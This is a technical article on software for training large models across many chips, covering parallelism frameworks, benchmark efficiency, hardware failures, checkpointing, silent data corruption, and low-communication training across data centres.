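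DistBelief used more machines by running many replicas of the model, which shared a parameter server split into shards across many machines. With ten shards, for example, each stored and updated a tenth of the parameters. A machine that held one part of the model contacted only the shards it needed. The system could use tens of thousands of processor cores for one model, and it trained a network with more than a billion parameters.

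The parameter server was hard to change because it was a C++ program built around simple updates, such as subtracting the gradient times the learning rate. An optimiser with momentum also keeps a running velocity for each parameter, so adding one meant changing how the server stored its data. According to *TensorFlow*, most users at Google were not comfortable making that change.

TensorFlow, DistBelief's successor, put the parameters and their updates into the same graph as the rest of the model, so a user could write a new optimiser in a few lines of Python. Each operation in the graph ran on one device. The programmer could name the device or give a looser instruction, such as any GPU on a certain machine. TensorFlow then split the graph into one piece per device. Where data had to pass between devices, it inserted a Send operation on the first and a matching Recv (receive) on the second.

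This worked well for models with embedding tables that could take up several terabytes. A program could split a table across many machines and look up each row on the machine that stored it, so only the rows in use crossed the network.

Google also hoped to automate the choice of devices. An early description of *TensorFlow* gives an algorithm that simulates a run of the graph and assigns each operation to the device that would finish it soonest. *TensorFlow Doing HPC* (2019) describes a much cruder default, which chose a GPU for any operation that could run on one and left the difficult decisions to the programmer.

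The bigger problem was that TensorFlow could only assign whole operations to chips. Splitting one matrix multiplication across 512 chips therefore required a graph with 512 smaller multiplications and all the transfers between them. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) explains that such programs became very large and were difficult to compile and optimise.

### One program for every chip

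Data parallelism avoids this problem because all the chips run the same program on different examples. Programmers call this SPMD, for "single program, multiple data". Shazeer and colleagues noticed that the batch is only one dimension of the arrays in a model, and that software could split the other dimensions across chips too.

In Mesh-TensorFlow, the programmer names the dimensions of each array, arranges the chips in a grid called a mesh, and writes a layout that assigns dimensions of the arrays to dimensions of the mesh. For example, a layout can divide the batch among the rows of the mesh and the hidden units of each layer among its columns, which combines data parallelism with tensor parallelism. The programmer can try another combination by changing only the layout.

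For a block of two layers, Shazeer and colleagues show that the ratio of communication to computation is proportional to

$$\frac{r}{b} + \frac{c}{d_h}$$

on a mesh of $r$ rows and $c$ columns, where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch and $d_h$ the number of hidden units. Suppose both are 4,096 and there are 1,024 chips. Dividing only the batch gives a ratio of $1{,}024/4{,}096$, or 0.25. On a 32-by-32 mesh, the ratio is $32/4{,}096 + 32/4{,}096$, or about 0.016, a sixteenth as much.

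Mesh-TensorFlow had its own versions of TensorFlow's operations, so users had to rewrite their models. The size of each dimension they split also had to be a multiple of the number of pieces. Mesh-TensorFlow was best suited to Google's own chips. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) notes that even on some machines with GPUs, most of the computation ran on the CPUs.

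Google's next system, GSPMD, removed the need to rewrite the model by moving the work into the XLA compiler. *GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how the programmer writes the model as if for a single giant chip and annotates a few arrays to show how to divide them. The compiler then determines how to divide the other arrays by following each dimension through the program. If the programmer divides the input by examples, for instance, the compiler divides the output of every layer by examples too. It uses only divisions that follow from the annotations, which makes the result easier to predict but sometimes makes the program slower than necessary.

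GSPMD can also treat a pipeline as a divided array. The program stacks the inputs of all the stages in one array and shifts its contents by one place at each step. When the programmer divides this array by stage, the compiler turns the shift into transfers between neighbouring chips. The stages must all do the same computation, which is true of most Transformer layers.

Alpa, a 2022 research system built on JAX and XLA, automatically chooses how to divide a model across chips. It estimates how long the model would take to run under many ways of cutting it into pipeline stages and dividing the arrays within each stage, then searches for the fastest combination. On the models its developers tested, it matched or beat layouts that specialists had tuned by hand. Large developers still mostly choose layouts themselves, because they train only a few very large models and can spend weeks tuning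 the layout for each.

### One multiplication, written both ways

The alternative to annotations is for engineers to write the communication themselves, usually in PyTorch. The difference shows up even in a tiny example:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad XW=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one chip holds the left column of $X$ and the top row of $W$, and another chip holds the rest. Each can multiply its own pieces:

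$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\15&18\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}14&16\\28&32\end{pmatrix}$$

The two results add up to $XW$, so the chips need an all-reduce. In GSPMD's notation, slightly simplified, the program is:

```
x = mesh_split(x, mesh, [-1, 0])
w = mesh_split(w, mesh, [0, -1])
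y = matmul(x, w)
```

The numbers in brackets refer to the rows and columns of each matrix. A 0 means "divide this along the first dimension of the mesh", and −1 means "don't divide this". The last line is the same as it would be on a single chip. The compiler adds the all-reduce because the multiplication sums over a dimension that the annotations divide.

In the explicit style, every chip runs these two lines on its own pieces:

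```
y = x_piece @ w_piece
all_reduce(y)
```

Here the programmer has to know that `y` is only a partial sum after the first line. If the second line is missing, the program still runs, but the first chip continues with 5 instead of 19. The programmer also has to make sure the backward pass handles the exchange correctly. Annotations prevent these mistakes because the compiler always produces a program equivalent to the single-chip version. A badly chosen annotation can still slow the program by causing unnecessary communication.

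Annotations also make it easy to try other layouts. On a two-dimensional mesh, a programmer can combine data and tensor parallelism by splitting the rows of $X$ across the mesh's first dimension and the columns of $W$ across its second. Changing the annotation for $W$ from `[-1, 1]` to `[0, 1]` also shards the weights among the replicas, much as in stage 3 of ZeRO, and the compiler adjusts the communication between chips to match.

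Writing the exchanges between chips by hand lets an engineer decide exactly when each one starts and what the chip computes in the meantime. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule for V3 depends on this control.

### Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and torchtitan

Most PyTorch users leave the explicit exchanges between chips to a library. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, for example, provides Transformer layers with the exchanges for the forward and backward passes built in. The user sets the number of chips for each kind of parallelism, and the library groups the chips accordingly. A model with an unusual layer takes more work, because someone has to write a parallel version of that layer first.

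Microsoft's DeepSpeed grew out of the work on ZeRO and requires fewer changes to a model. It wraps an existing PyTorch model, and the user selects the ZeRO stage in a configuration file. This works for almost any model because sharding the training state does not depend on what the layers compute.

PyTorch's DTensor (short for "distributed tensor") borrows from the compiler approach. For each array, DTensor records whether the chips hold different pieces of it, full copies, or partial sums that still need adding. When an operation needs the array in another form, PyTorch can exchange the necessary data between chips automatically, or the programmer can request the exchange. Unlike GSPMD, it does this one operation at a time, without needing the whole graph. The PyTorch team's training program, torchtitan, uses DTensor to combine FSDP with tensor parallelism and also supports pipeline and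 context parallelism. Torchtitan keeps the code for dividing a model separate from the model's code.

The compiler systems have also moved towards explicit control. GSPMD has a manual mode, in which the programmer writes code for one chip's piece of the data while the compiler handles the rest of the program. Xu and colleagues added it for cases that the compiler handled inefficiently. As the compiler improved, programmers came to use the mode mainly for pipelines. JAX offers the same option through the `shard_map` function.

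### Pathways

In most large training runs, each server starts its own copy of the same Python program, and each copy sends instructions only to the chips in that server. The copies stay synchronized because they run the same code and wait for each other at every collective operation. JAX normally works this way, as do Megatron-LM and torchtitan. Instructions reach the chips quickly because they don't cross the network. But this design is awkward when groups of chips do different jobs, as in reinforcement learning, where some chips generate text while others train the model.

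Google's Pathways instead uses a single controller program, which can assign different work to different groups of chips. TensorFlow also had a central master, but delays waste more computing time with thousands of fast chips. If the chips had to wait for an instruction to cross the data centre before every computation, they would often sit idle. Pathways therefore sends instructions before the chips have finished their earlier work. *Pathways* (2022) reports that the framework matched the performance of ordinary JAX on very large systems for all but the smallest computations, which finish too quickly to hide the delay in sending instructions. A central scheduler can also let several programs take turns on the same chips.

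Google used Pathways in 2022 to train PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on two groups of 3,072 TPUs each. A year later, its report on the first Gemini models described one Python process directing the entire training run.

### Measured efficiency

The best-documented runs with these systems all used roughly 40 to 60% of their chips' peak speed. (Mesh-TensorFlow and GSPMD reported cores, of which the TPUs they used have two per chip.)

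| Software | Parameters | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh-TensorFlow, 2018 | 5 billion | 256 TPU v2 | 52% |
| GSPMD, 2021 | up to 1 trillion | up to 1,024 TPU v3 | 50–62% |
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | 1 trillion | 3,072 A100 | 39% |
| Pathways (PaLM), 2022 | 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Meta's PyTorch-based system (Llama 3), 2024 | 405 billion | 16,384 H100 | 41% |

Percentage of peak speed is a poor basis for ranking the frameworks. The older papers did not all count operations in the same way, and the hardware differs too. An H100 has about 22 times the peak speed of a TPU v2 chip, so it must receive data much faster to reach the same percentage.

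MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, allows fairer comparisons. Each test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page. Submitters run a test several times, discard the fastest and slowest results and average the rest, but the average is still uncertain by very roughly 5% for most tests. Everyone in the closed division must use the same model, while submitters in the open division can change it.

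The latest round, version 6.1, came out on November 16, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compared its new Vera Rubin systems with its previous GB300 systems on all seven tests. With 1,024 GPUs each, Vera Rubin was twice as fast at training DeepSeek-V3. On the other tests, which used 64 to 128 GPUs, it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. These ratios mostly reflect better chips and faster links, so they provide little evidence about the choice of framework.

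*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the time for the DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four, which is 97% of the ideal speed-up. The largest entries in the round, from NVIDIA and Microsoft Azure, used 10,240 GPUs of the previous generation.

Scaling gets harder at that size. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) reports that in the June 2026 round, the cloud company CoreWeave took 5.54 minutes for the same test on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. The first doubling achieved 90% of the ideal speed-up and the second 76%. One likely reason is the batch size. The test requires at least 15,360 sequences per step, which is 15 per GPU on 1,024 GPUs but fewer than two on 8,192. A model that needs more arithmetic per token, such as a large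 dense one, can scale better. On an earlier test with Llama 3.1 405B, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports 90% of ideal performance between 512 and 8,192 GPUs.

These tests leave out most of what makes a real run difficult. DeepSeek took nearly two months to pretrain V3, while the test takes minutes, too short for hardware failures to matter much. The test also starts from a trained model. MLCommons (2026) found that the load would otherwise be uneven across experts for about half of the test, so it trained the starting checkpoint for another 50 steps to balance it. The load is now balanced for more than 98% of the test. This resembles the later part of a real run but excludes the early period, when some chips have far more work than others.

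MLPerf's Llama 3.1 405B test starts from Meta's finished model because results varied too much from run to run when MLCommons first tried a checkpoint trained on 32 billion tokens. No MLPerf test measures how long engineers spent tuning the software, which may matter more to a smaller developer than a few percentage points of speed.

### Who uses what in 2026

PyTorch is the most common base for large-scale training software. Meta uses it for Llama, the Allen Institute for AI uses it for OLMo, and NVIDIA's Megatron software is built on it. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, but has published little about the software behind its recent models. Google and Anthropic use JAX. Apple used JAX through its own library, AXLearn, for the language models it described in 2024, and xAI used JAX for its first Grok model in 2023.

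Many developers also write their own training systems. DeepSeek trained V3 with its own framework, HAI-LLM, and Meta added its own parallelism code to PyTorch for Llama 3. It is therefore hard to tell from the name of the underlying framework how a company divides its models across chips.

The main frameworks all run on more than one maker's chips. JAX runs on both GPUs and TPUs because XLA compiles for both, and PyTorch supports NVIDIA and AMD GPUs directly and can run on TPUs through XLA. In the November MLPerf round, Google (2026) published ten results on a mix of its own Ironwood TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. The large-scale training software on top of these frameworks is less portable. Pathways was designed for TPUs, and Megatron-LM for NVIDIA GPUs. AMD's entries in the June round used Primus, which AMD developed for training on its own GPUs.

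A program moved to another maker's chips may run slowly until engineers replace hand-tuned routines such as FlashAttention and choose a new layout to suit the new chips' memory and links. NVIDIA had to change the layout for DeepSeek-V3 even between two generations of its own GPUs.

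## Chip failures and recovery in long runs

When one GPU fails during a synchronous run, all the others soon stop. The rest of its replica is missing part of the model and can't finish the step, and the other replicas can't complete the gradient exchange because an all-reduce needs data from every member. They wait until the software times out, which takes about ten minutes by default in PyTorch. Communication libraries usually set the members of each group at the start, so the run can't continue without the failed chip. The software has to stop the job, replace the faulty machine, reconnect all the GPUs and load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Every chip then repeats the steps since that checkpoint.

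### How often chips fail

During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Individual chips were quite reliable, with about one interruption per 5.8 years of GPU time. Meta also interrupted training 47 times for planned work such as firmware updates. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption, planned or unexpected, took away less than 17 minutes of training.

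At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested this kind of extrapolation on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters. They found that the time between failures shrank in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs, at least for jobs with 32 to about 4,000 GPUs.

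The rate per chip is much less predictable. On one of the clusters, it varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. It averaged 6.5, which would mean a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Llama 3's rate was 3.8. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes.

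### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint interrupts training, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the best compromise, which Young first worked out in 1974. Let $T_f$ be the average time between failures, $T_c$ the time between checkpoints, $T_s$ the time each save stalls training and $T_r$ the time to restart. Between two failures there are $T_f/T_c$ saves, and a failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the time lost per failure is

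$$\frac{T_f}{T_c}\,T_s + \frac{T_c}{2} + T_r$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $T_c$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{T_f T_s}{T_c^2} + \frac{1}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}$$

At this interval, saving and repeated work cost the same amount of time, and together they cost one interval per failure.

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
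| Best interval if a save stalls training for 30 seconds | 13.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 7% | 18% |
| Best interval if a save stalls training for 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Time lost to restarts of 10 minutes each | 5% | 33% |

$T_s$ includes only the part of a save during which training stops. Most of the save can happen in the background, after each GPU has copied its data to the server's ordinary memory.

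ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has almost eliminated the stall from saving checkpoints. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, ByteRobust, which saves a checkpoint at every step. ByteRobust copies each GPU's data into its own server's memory and sends a second copy to another server when the network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save stalled training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for Megatron's standard method, and saving at every step slowed training by less than 1%.

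With checkpoints this frequent, a run repeats little work after a failure, and most of the remaining delay comes from finding the faulty machine and restarting. *SCOUT* (2026) also identifies diagnosis as the new bottleneck.

### Finding and replacing the faulty machine

ByteRobust keeps a few spare machines switched on, with the software installed and the hardware tested. It estimates from past failure rates how many machines might fail at once and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases. A job with 1,024 machines needs only four spares. In ByteDance's tests, these spares cut the average recovery time by a factor of up to 11, compared with sending the whole job back to the queue.

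When a job hangs without an error message, ByteRobust compares what the program is doing on every machine. Most healthy machines will be at the same point in the code. The software finds the parallel group, such as one pipeline, that the machines at other points have in common, and replaces all of that group's machines. This may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but it wastes less GPU time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a precise diagnosis.

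A chip that slows down without failing is hard to spot because every other chip slows down with it. Salpekar and colleagues look at how long each GPU spends in collective operations. Healthy GPUs reach these operations early and wait for the slow one, so the GPU with the lowest total time is most likely at fault. A related tool works out which GPU the others are waiting for when a job hangs. Meta tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

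ByteRobust achieved its best production result when ByteDance trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on productive training, reached 97%. The share was slightly lower in a one-month run with a mixture-of-experts model, partly because that model's custom code needed more fixes and restarts.

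Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in the three-month run, or about two a day, including planned code changes. With 97% of the time spent training, the run lost roughly 22 minutes per incident. A 100,000-GPU run that lost 22 minutes every half hour would spend most of its time recovering.

### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers without any error message. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google expected this silent data corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of production use. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one incident every 19 hours. The gradient exchange makes the problem worse by adding one chip's wrong gradient to the sum that every replica uses.

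Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied the effects of real faults using 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for giving wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server that ran exactly the same training. The healthy servers always agreed with one another to the last bit, so any difference between a pair came from corruption.

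Within a single step, the error was never more than about 5% of the size of the gradient. Over a longer period of pretraining, the loss looked normal but the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy server. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models, training them further on specific tasks. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy one did, but on some the loss suddenly spiked, and in a few cases this ruined the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which used simulated faults, also found that a normal-looking loss can hide corruption.

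Repeating a calculation and comparing the answers can reveal chip errors. During the training of Gemini 2.5, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the software repeated 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 steps overall. The software usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs.

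In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that recomputing the latest step also worked well against artificial faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But a check that starts only when something looks wrong could miss the slow drift that Ma and colleagues observed.

ByteDance finds the faulty machine by rerunning the job twice on small groups of machines, grouped differently each time. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first rerun might use groups of four neighbours, and the second might put every sixth machine in the same group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong in the first rerun and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong in the second, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups.

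Such searches can still be slow. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, engineers traced 37 interruptions with numerical causes to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. By the time anyone notices corruption, the latest checkpoints may contain it, so engineers need to keep some older ones.

### Restarting one replica at a time

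Restarts take longer on bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes.

Google avoided most full restarts in the Gemini 2.5 run, which used several groups of 8,960 TPUs. After a local failure, training continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of normal speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with at least ten minutes if the whole run had waited for replacements. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, although about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

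Google has published few details of its method, but Meta has described its system, FT-HSDP, at length. FT-HSDP shards the training state within each replica. When a chip fails, it restarts only the replica with that chip while the others keep training.

This required a new way to exchange gradients. With NVIDIA's NCCL library, GPUs run the exchange themselves, but GPUs are poorly suited to handling errors and changing the list of members. In Meta's version, ordinary processors (CPUs) manage the connections while the GPUs move and add the data. If one replica fails, the CPUs drop its GPUs from the rings that exchange gradients and reconnect the rest. In Meta's tests, the new exchange was about as fast as NCCL's.

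A failure in the middle of an exchange can leave some GPUs with the finished sum and others without it. Each replica therefore checks whether all its GPUs have finished. If they have, it updates its parameters; otherwise it discards the gradients and tries again. This means one replica may get a step ahead of another, which then has to catch up.

Suppose three replicas are about to start step 100 when a fourth returns, having last trained at step 96. While the others compute step 100, the fourth copies their training state from the end of step 99. It has no gradient for step 100, so it sends zeros. If the other three have gradients of 2, 3 and 7 for some parameter, all four replicas receive a sum of 12 and make the same update. They then start step 101 with identical parameters. If the copying takes less time than a step, which lasts about 20 seconds, the healthy replicas don't have to wait.

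Meta tested recovery from a failure once at full scale, on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The GPUs were split among 12 replicas of a dense model with several trillion parameters, and engineers deliberately shut one replica down. Training stopped for about three minutes, continued with 11 replicas, and stopped for about 100 seconds more when the twelfth rejoined. Meta traced 90 seconds of the first stop to a bug and to a feature that smooths out changes in power use. It had since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the delay from the power feature, but had not repeated the test.

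Salpekar and colleagues put the total stall at three minutes, which seems to assume that both fixes work. They also assume a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart of 10 minutes then leaves 8 minutes of training, or 44%. With FT-HSDP, the run loses 3 minutes completely and trains with 11 of 12 replicas for the other 7:

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

With the stalls Meta measured, the result would be about 72%. The same calculation for the other two failure rates shows that the benefit also depends heavily on the failure rate.

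| Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs | Full restart | Only the affected replica restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's assumption) | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate) | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes (Meta's 32,000-GPU run) | 80% | 93% |

The figures for full restarts are somewhat too high because they leave out the work repeated after loading a checkpoint. With FT-HSDP, the surviving replicas already have the current parameters and repeat at most one step.

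A missing replica makes the batch smaller, which could affect the quality of the model. Meta tested this on only 256 GPUs, with mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion parameters per token and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Even when three replicas at a time were missing for thousands of steps, the loss and the scores on tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics ended up indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. Temporary fluctuations were smaller when the learning rate was scaled with the square root of the share of replicas still working. The full-scale test was too short to show whether this also holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

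### Simulated systems

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the batch complete when replicas fail by assigning each portion of it to more than one replica. Suppose a batch has portions A, B, C and D, and four replicas are assigned AB, BC, CD and DA. Normally each replica processes only its first portion. If the first replica fails, the fourth can process A after D, but the step then takes about twice as long. With more copies of each portion, the run can survive more failures. After a failure, the software reorders the portions so that the remaining replicas cover the whole batch in as few rounds as possible.

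Lee and colleagues simulated 600,000 H100s with a failure every five minutes and full restarts that took an hour. Training with checkpoints alone made almost no progress. With the best settings, SPARe took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures. This was 40 to 52% less time than simple replication, in which every replica processes all its portions at every step.

The SPARe simulation did not include Meta's method, which would probably be faster in most cases because a replica failure loses only that replica's share of the work. SPARe's advantage is that each update still uses the full batch. The simulation also assumes that the remaining GPUs can drop a failed replica from the gradient exchange in 0.1 seconds. In Meta's real test, detecting and handling the failure and repeating the step took three minutes.

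In *Leto*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) address failures that crash the program but leave the hardware usable. A separate process keeps the model in GPU memory, and a standby copy of the training program is ready to take over. On clusters of up to 72 A100s, this was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems they tested. They also report over 95% effective training time on 131,072 GPUs, but that figure comes from a simulation that included only this kind of failure. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same machines resolved just 23% of failures.

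## Training across data centres and over the internet

Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs used four buildings close together. Developers have begun to spread runs over sites much further apart, mainly because of the electricity they need. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares planned data centres of 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts with the world's largest aluminium smelters. Finding five gigawatts in one place is hard even in the United States, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but several counties or states could each supply part of it. Smaller sites also need less land each, and a developer can build several at the same time.

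Training for longer on the same chips is only a temporary alternative. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

The main difficulty is exchanging gradients. A model with a trillion parameters has 2 terabytes of 16-bit gradients. If two sites each hold a replica and share a 100-gigabit-per-second link, each must send 2 terabytes to the other at every step. This takes 160 seconds, while a step of Llama 3 405B took about 6 seconds of arithmetic. If the sites exchanged data only once every 500 steps, the average transfer time would fall to about 0.3 seconds per step.

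### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a Google DeepMind method that needs so few exchanges. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, $\theta$.
2. Each site trains its own copy for $H$ steps on its own share of the data, using a variant of Adam as the inner optimiser. Site $m$ ends up with parameters $\theta_m$.
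3. Each site computes how far its parameters have moved, $\Delta_m = \theta - \theta_m$.
4. The sites average these changes to get $\Delta$.
5. An outer optimiser updates $\theta$, treating $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient. All the sites start the next round from the result.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total $v$ of earlier changes:

$$v' = \mu v + \Delta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\,(\Delta + \mu v')$$

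Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and two sites move it to 9.0 and 9.4. The average change is 0.8, so averaging the two copies would give 9.2. With $\eta = 0.7$, $\mu = 0.9$ and no earlier changes, the outer optimiser moves the parameter by 1.06, to 8.94. If the average change in the next round is 0.8 again, the optimiser moves the parameter by 1.52. Douillard and colleagues got much better models with this optimiser than by plain averaging.

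The copies' weights diverge during each round, so DiLoCo is not equivalent to ordinary data parallelism. In the 2023 experiments, eight workers still matched synchronous training on a standard web-text dataset, with 500 times less communication. But the models were tiny, with 60 to 400 million parameters, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026).

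More sites also make DiLoCo less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one replica to eight does as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as ordinary training. This is a very rough guess because it extrapolates from eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many.

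### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. After 500 steps, the two sites in the example would still have to send 2 terabytes at once and wait 160 seconds. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) solves this by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The chips keep training during an exchange and apply its result a few steps late, which makes little difference to the model if the delay is short. The sites also send 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques together need 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

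If a trillion-parameter model were split into 24 fragments and one fragment were exchanged at each step, each exchange would send about 21 gigabytes in 4-bit numbers. The 100-gigabit link could carry this in 1.7 seconds while the chips were computing.

In both versions, one slow or broken site still delays all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this dependence. Each site sends its fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one, and then a little longer if there is time. It combines the fragments it has, giving more weight to sites that have processed more tokens, and sends back the result. The sites keep training throughout.

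Another problem is that averaging the changes from many sites shrinks them, because they point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. The average of $M$ changes is only about $1/\sqrt{M}$ times as long as each one, or about a quarter as long with 16 sites. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained with 16 simulated sites, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7% to 54.5%, and on image tests from 28.2% to 33.6%.

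With eight sites, the models were about as good as those from ordinary training. The table gives average scores on text and image tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1% / 38.2% | 54.4% / 37.6% |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5% / 50.6% | 64.9% / 52.1% |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1% / 58.7% | 69.8% / 58.8% |

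Scores also matched for a 9-billion-parameter model. Compressing the exchanged updates from 16 to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

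The method also works well when chips fail. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. Eight decoupled groups spent 88% of the time on useful training, compared with 58% for a single synchronous run that could continue without its broken parts. In another test, the groups used two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds. Waiting for every group reduced useful time to 84%, while the decoupled version stayed at 100% with similar scores.

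These are good results, but the 5-billion-parameter run took only about $3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Llama 3 405B's training compute, so the method's overhead for a frontier model is still uncertain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which studies how to find hidden training runs, relies on simulations for this reason. In those simulations, memory and bandwidth limits added much overhead only when a run had many sites, little memory and slow links.

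### A few large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own clusters and communities that train models over the internet. The companies don't need DiLoCo because they can afford fast, dedicated fibre. Exchanging 2 terabytes in 10 seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second, which a single pair of modern optical fibres can carry.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in several data centres at once. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronous data parallelism across more than one data centre. With this method, only gradients have to travel between sites, as in Meta's four-building test.

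DiLoCo could still let these companies use spare or older chips at distant sites without building a new network, since existing connections between data centres can often provide 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Douillard. Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread runs over long distances. Its example of a widely spread run used 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites.

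### Many small sites

Projects that train over the internet have much slower links. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that, with ordinary data parallelism and 32-bit gradients, a single gradient exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 8 days over such a connection, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

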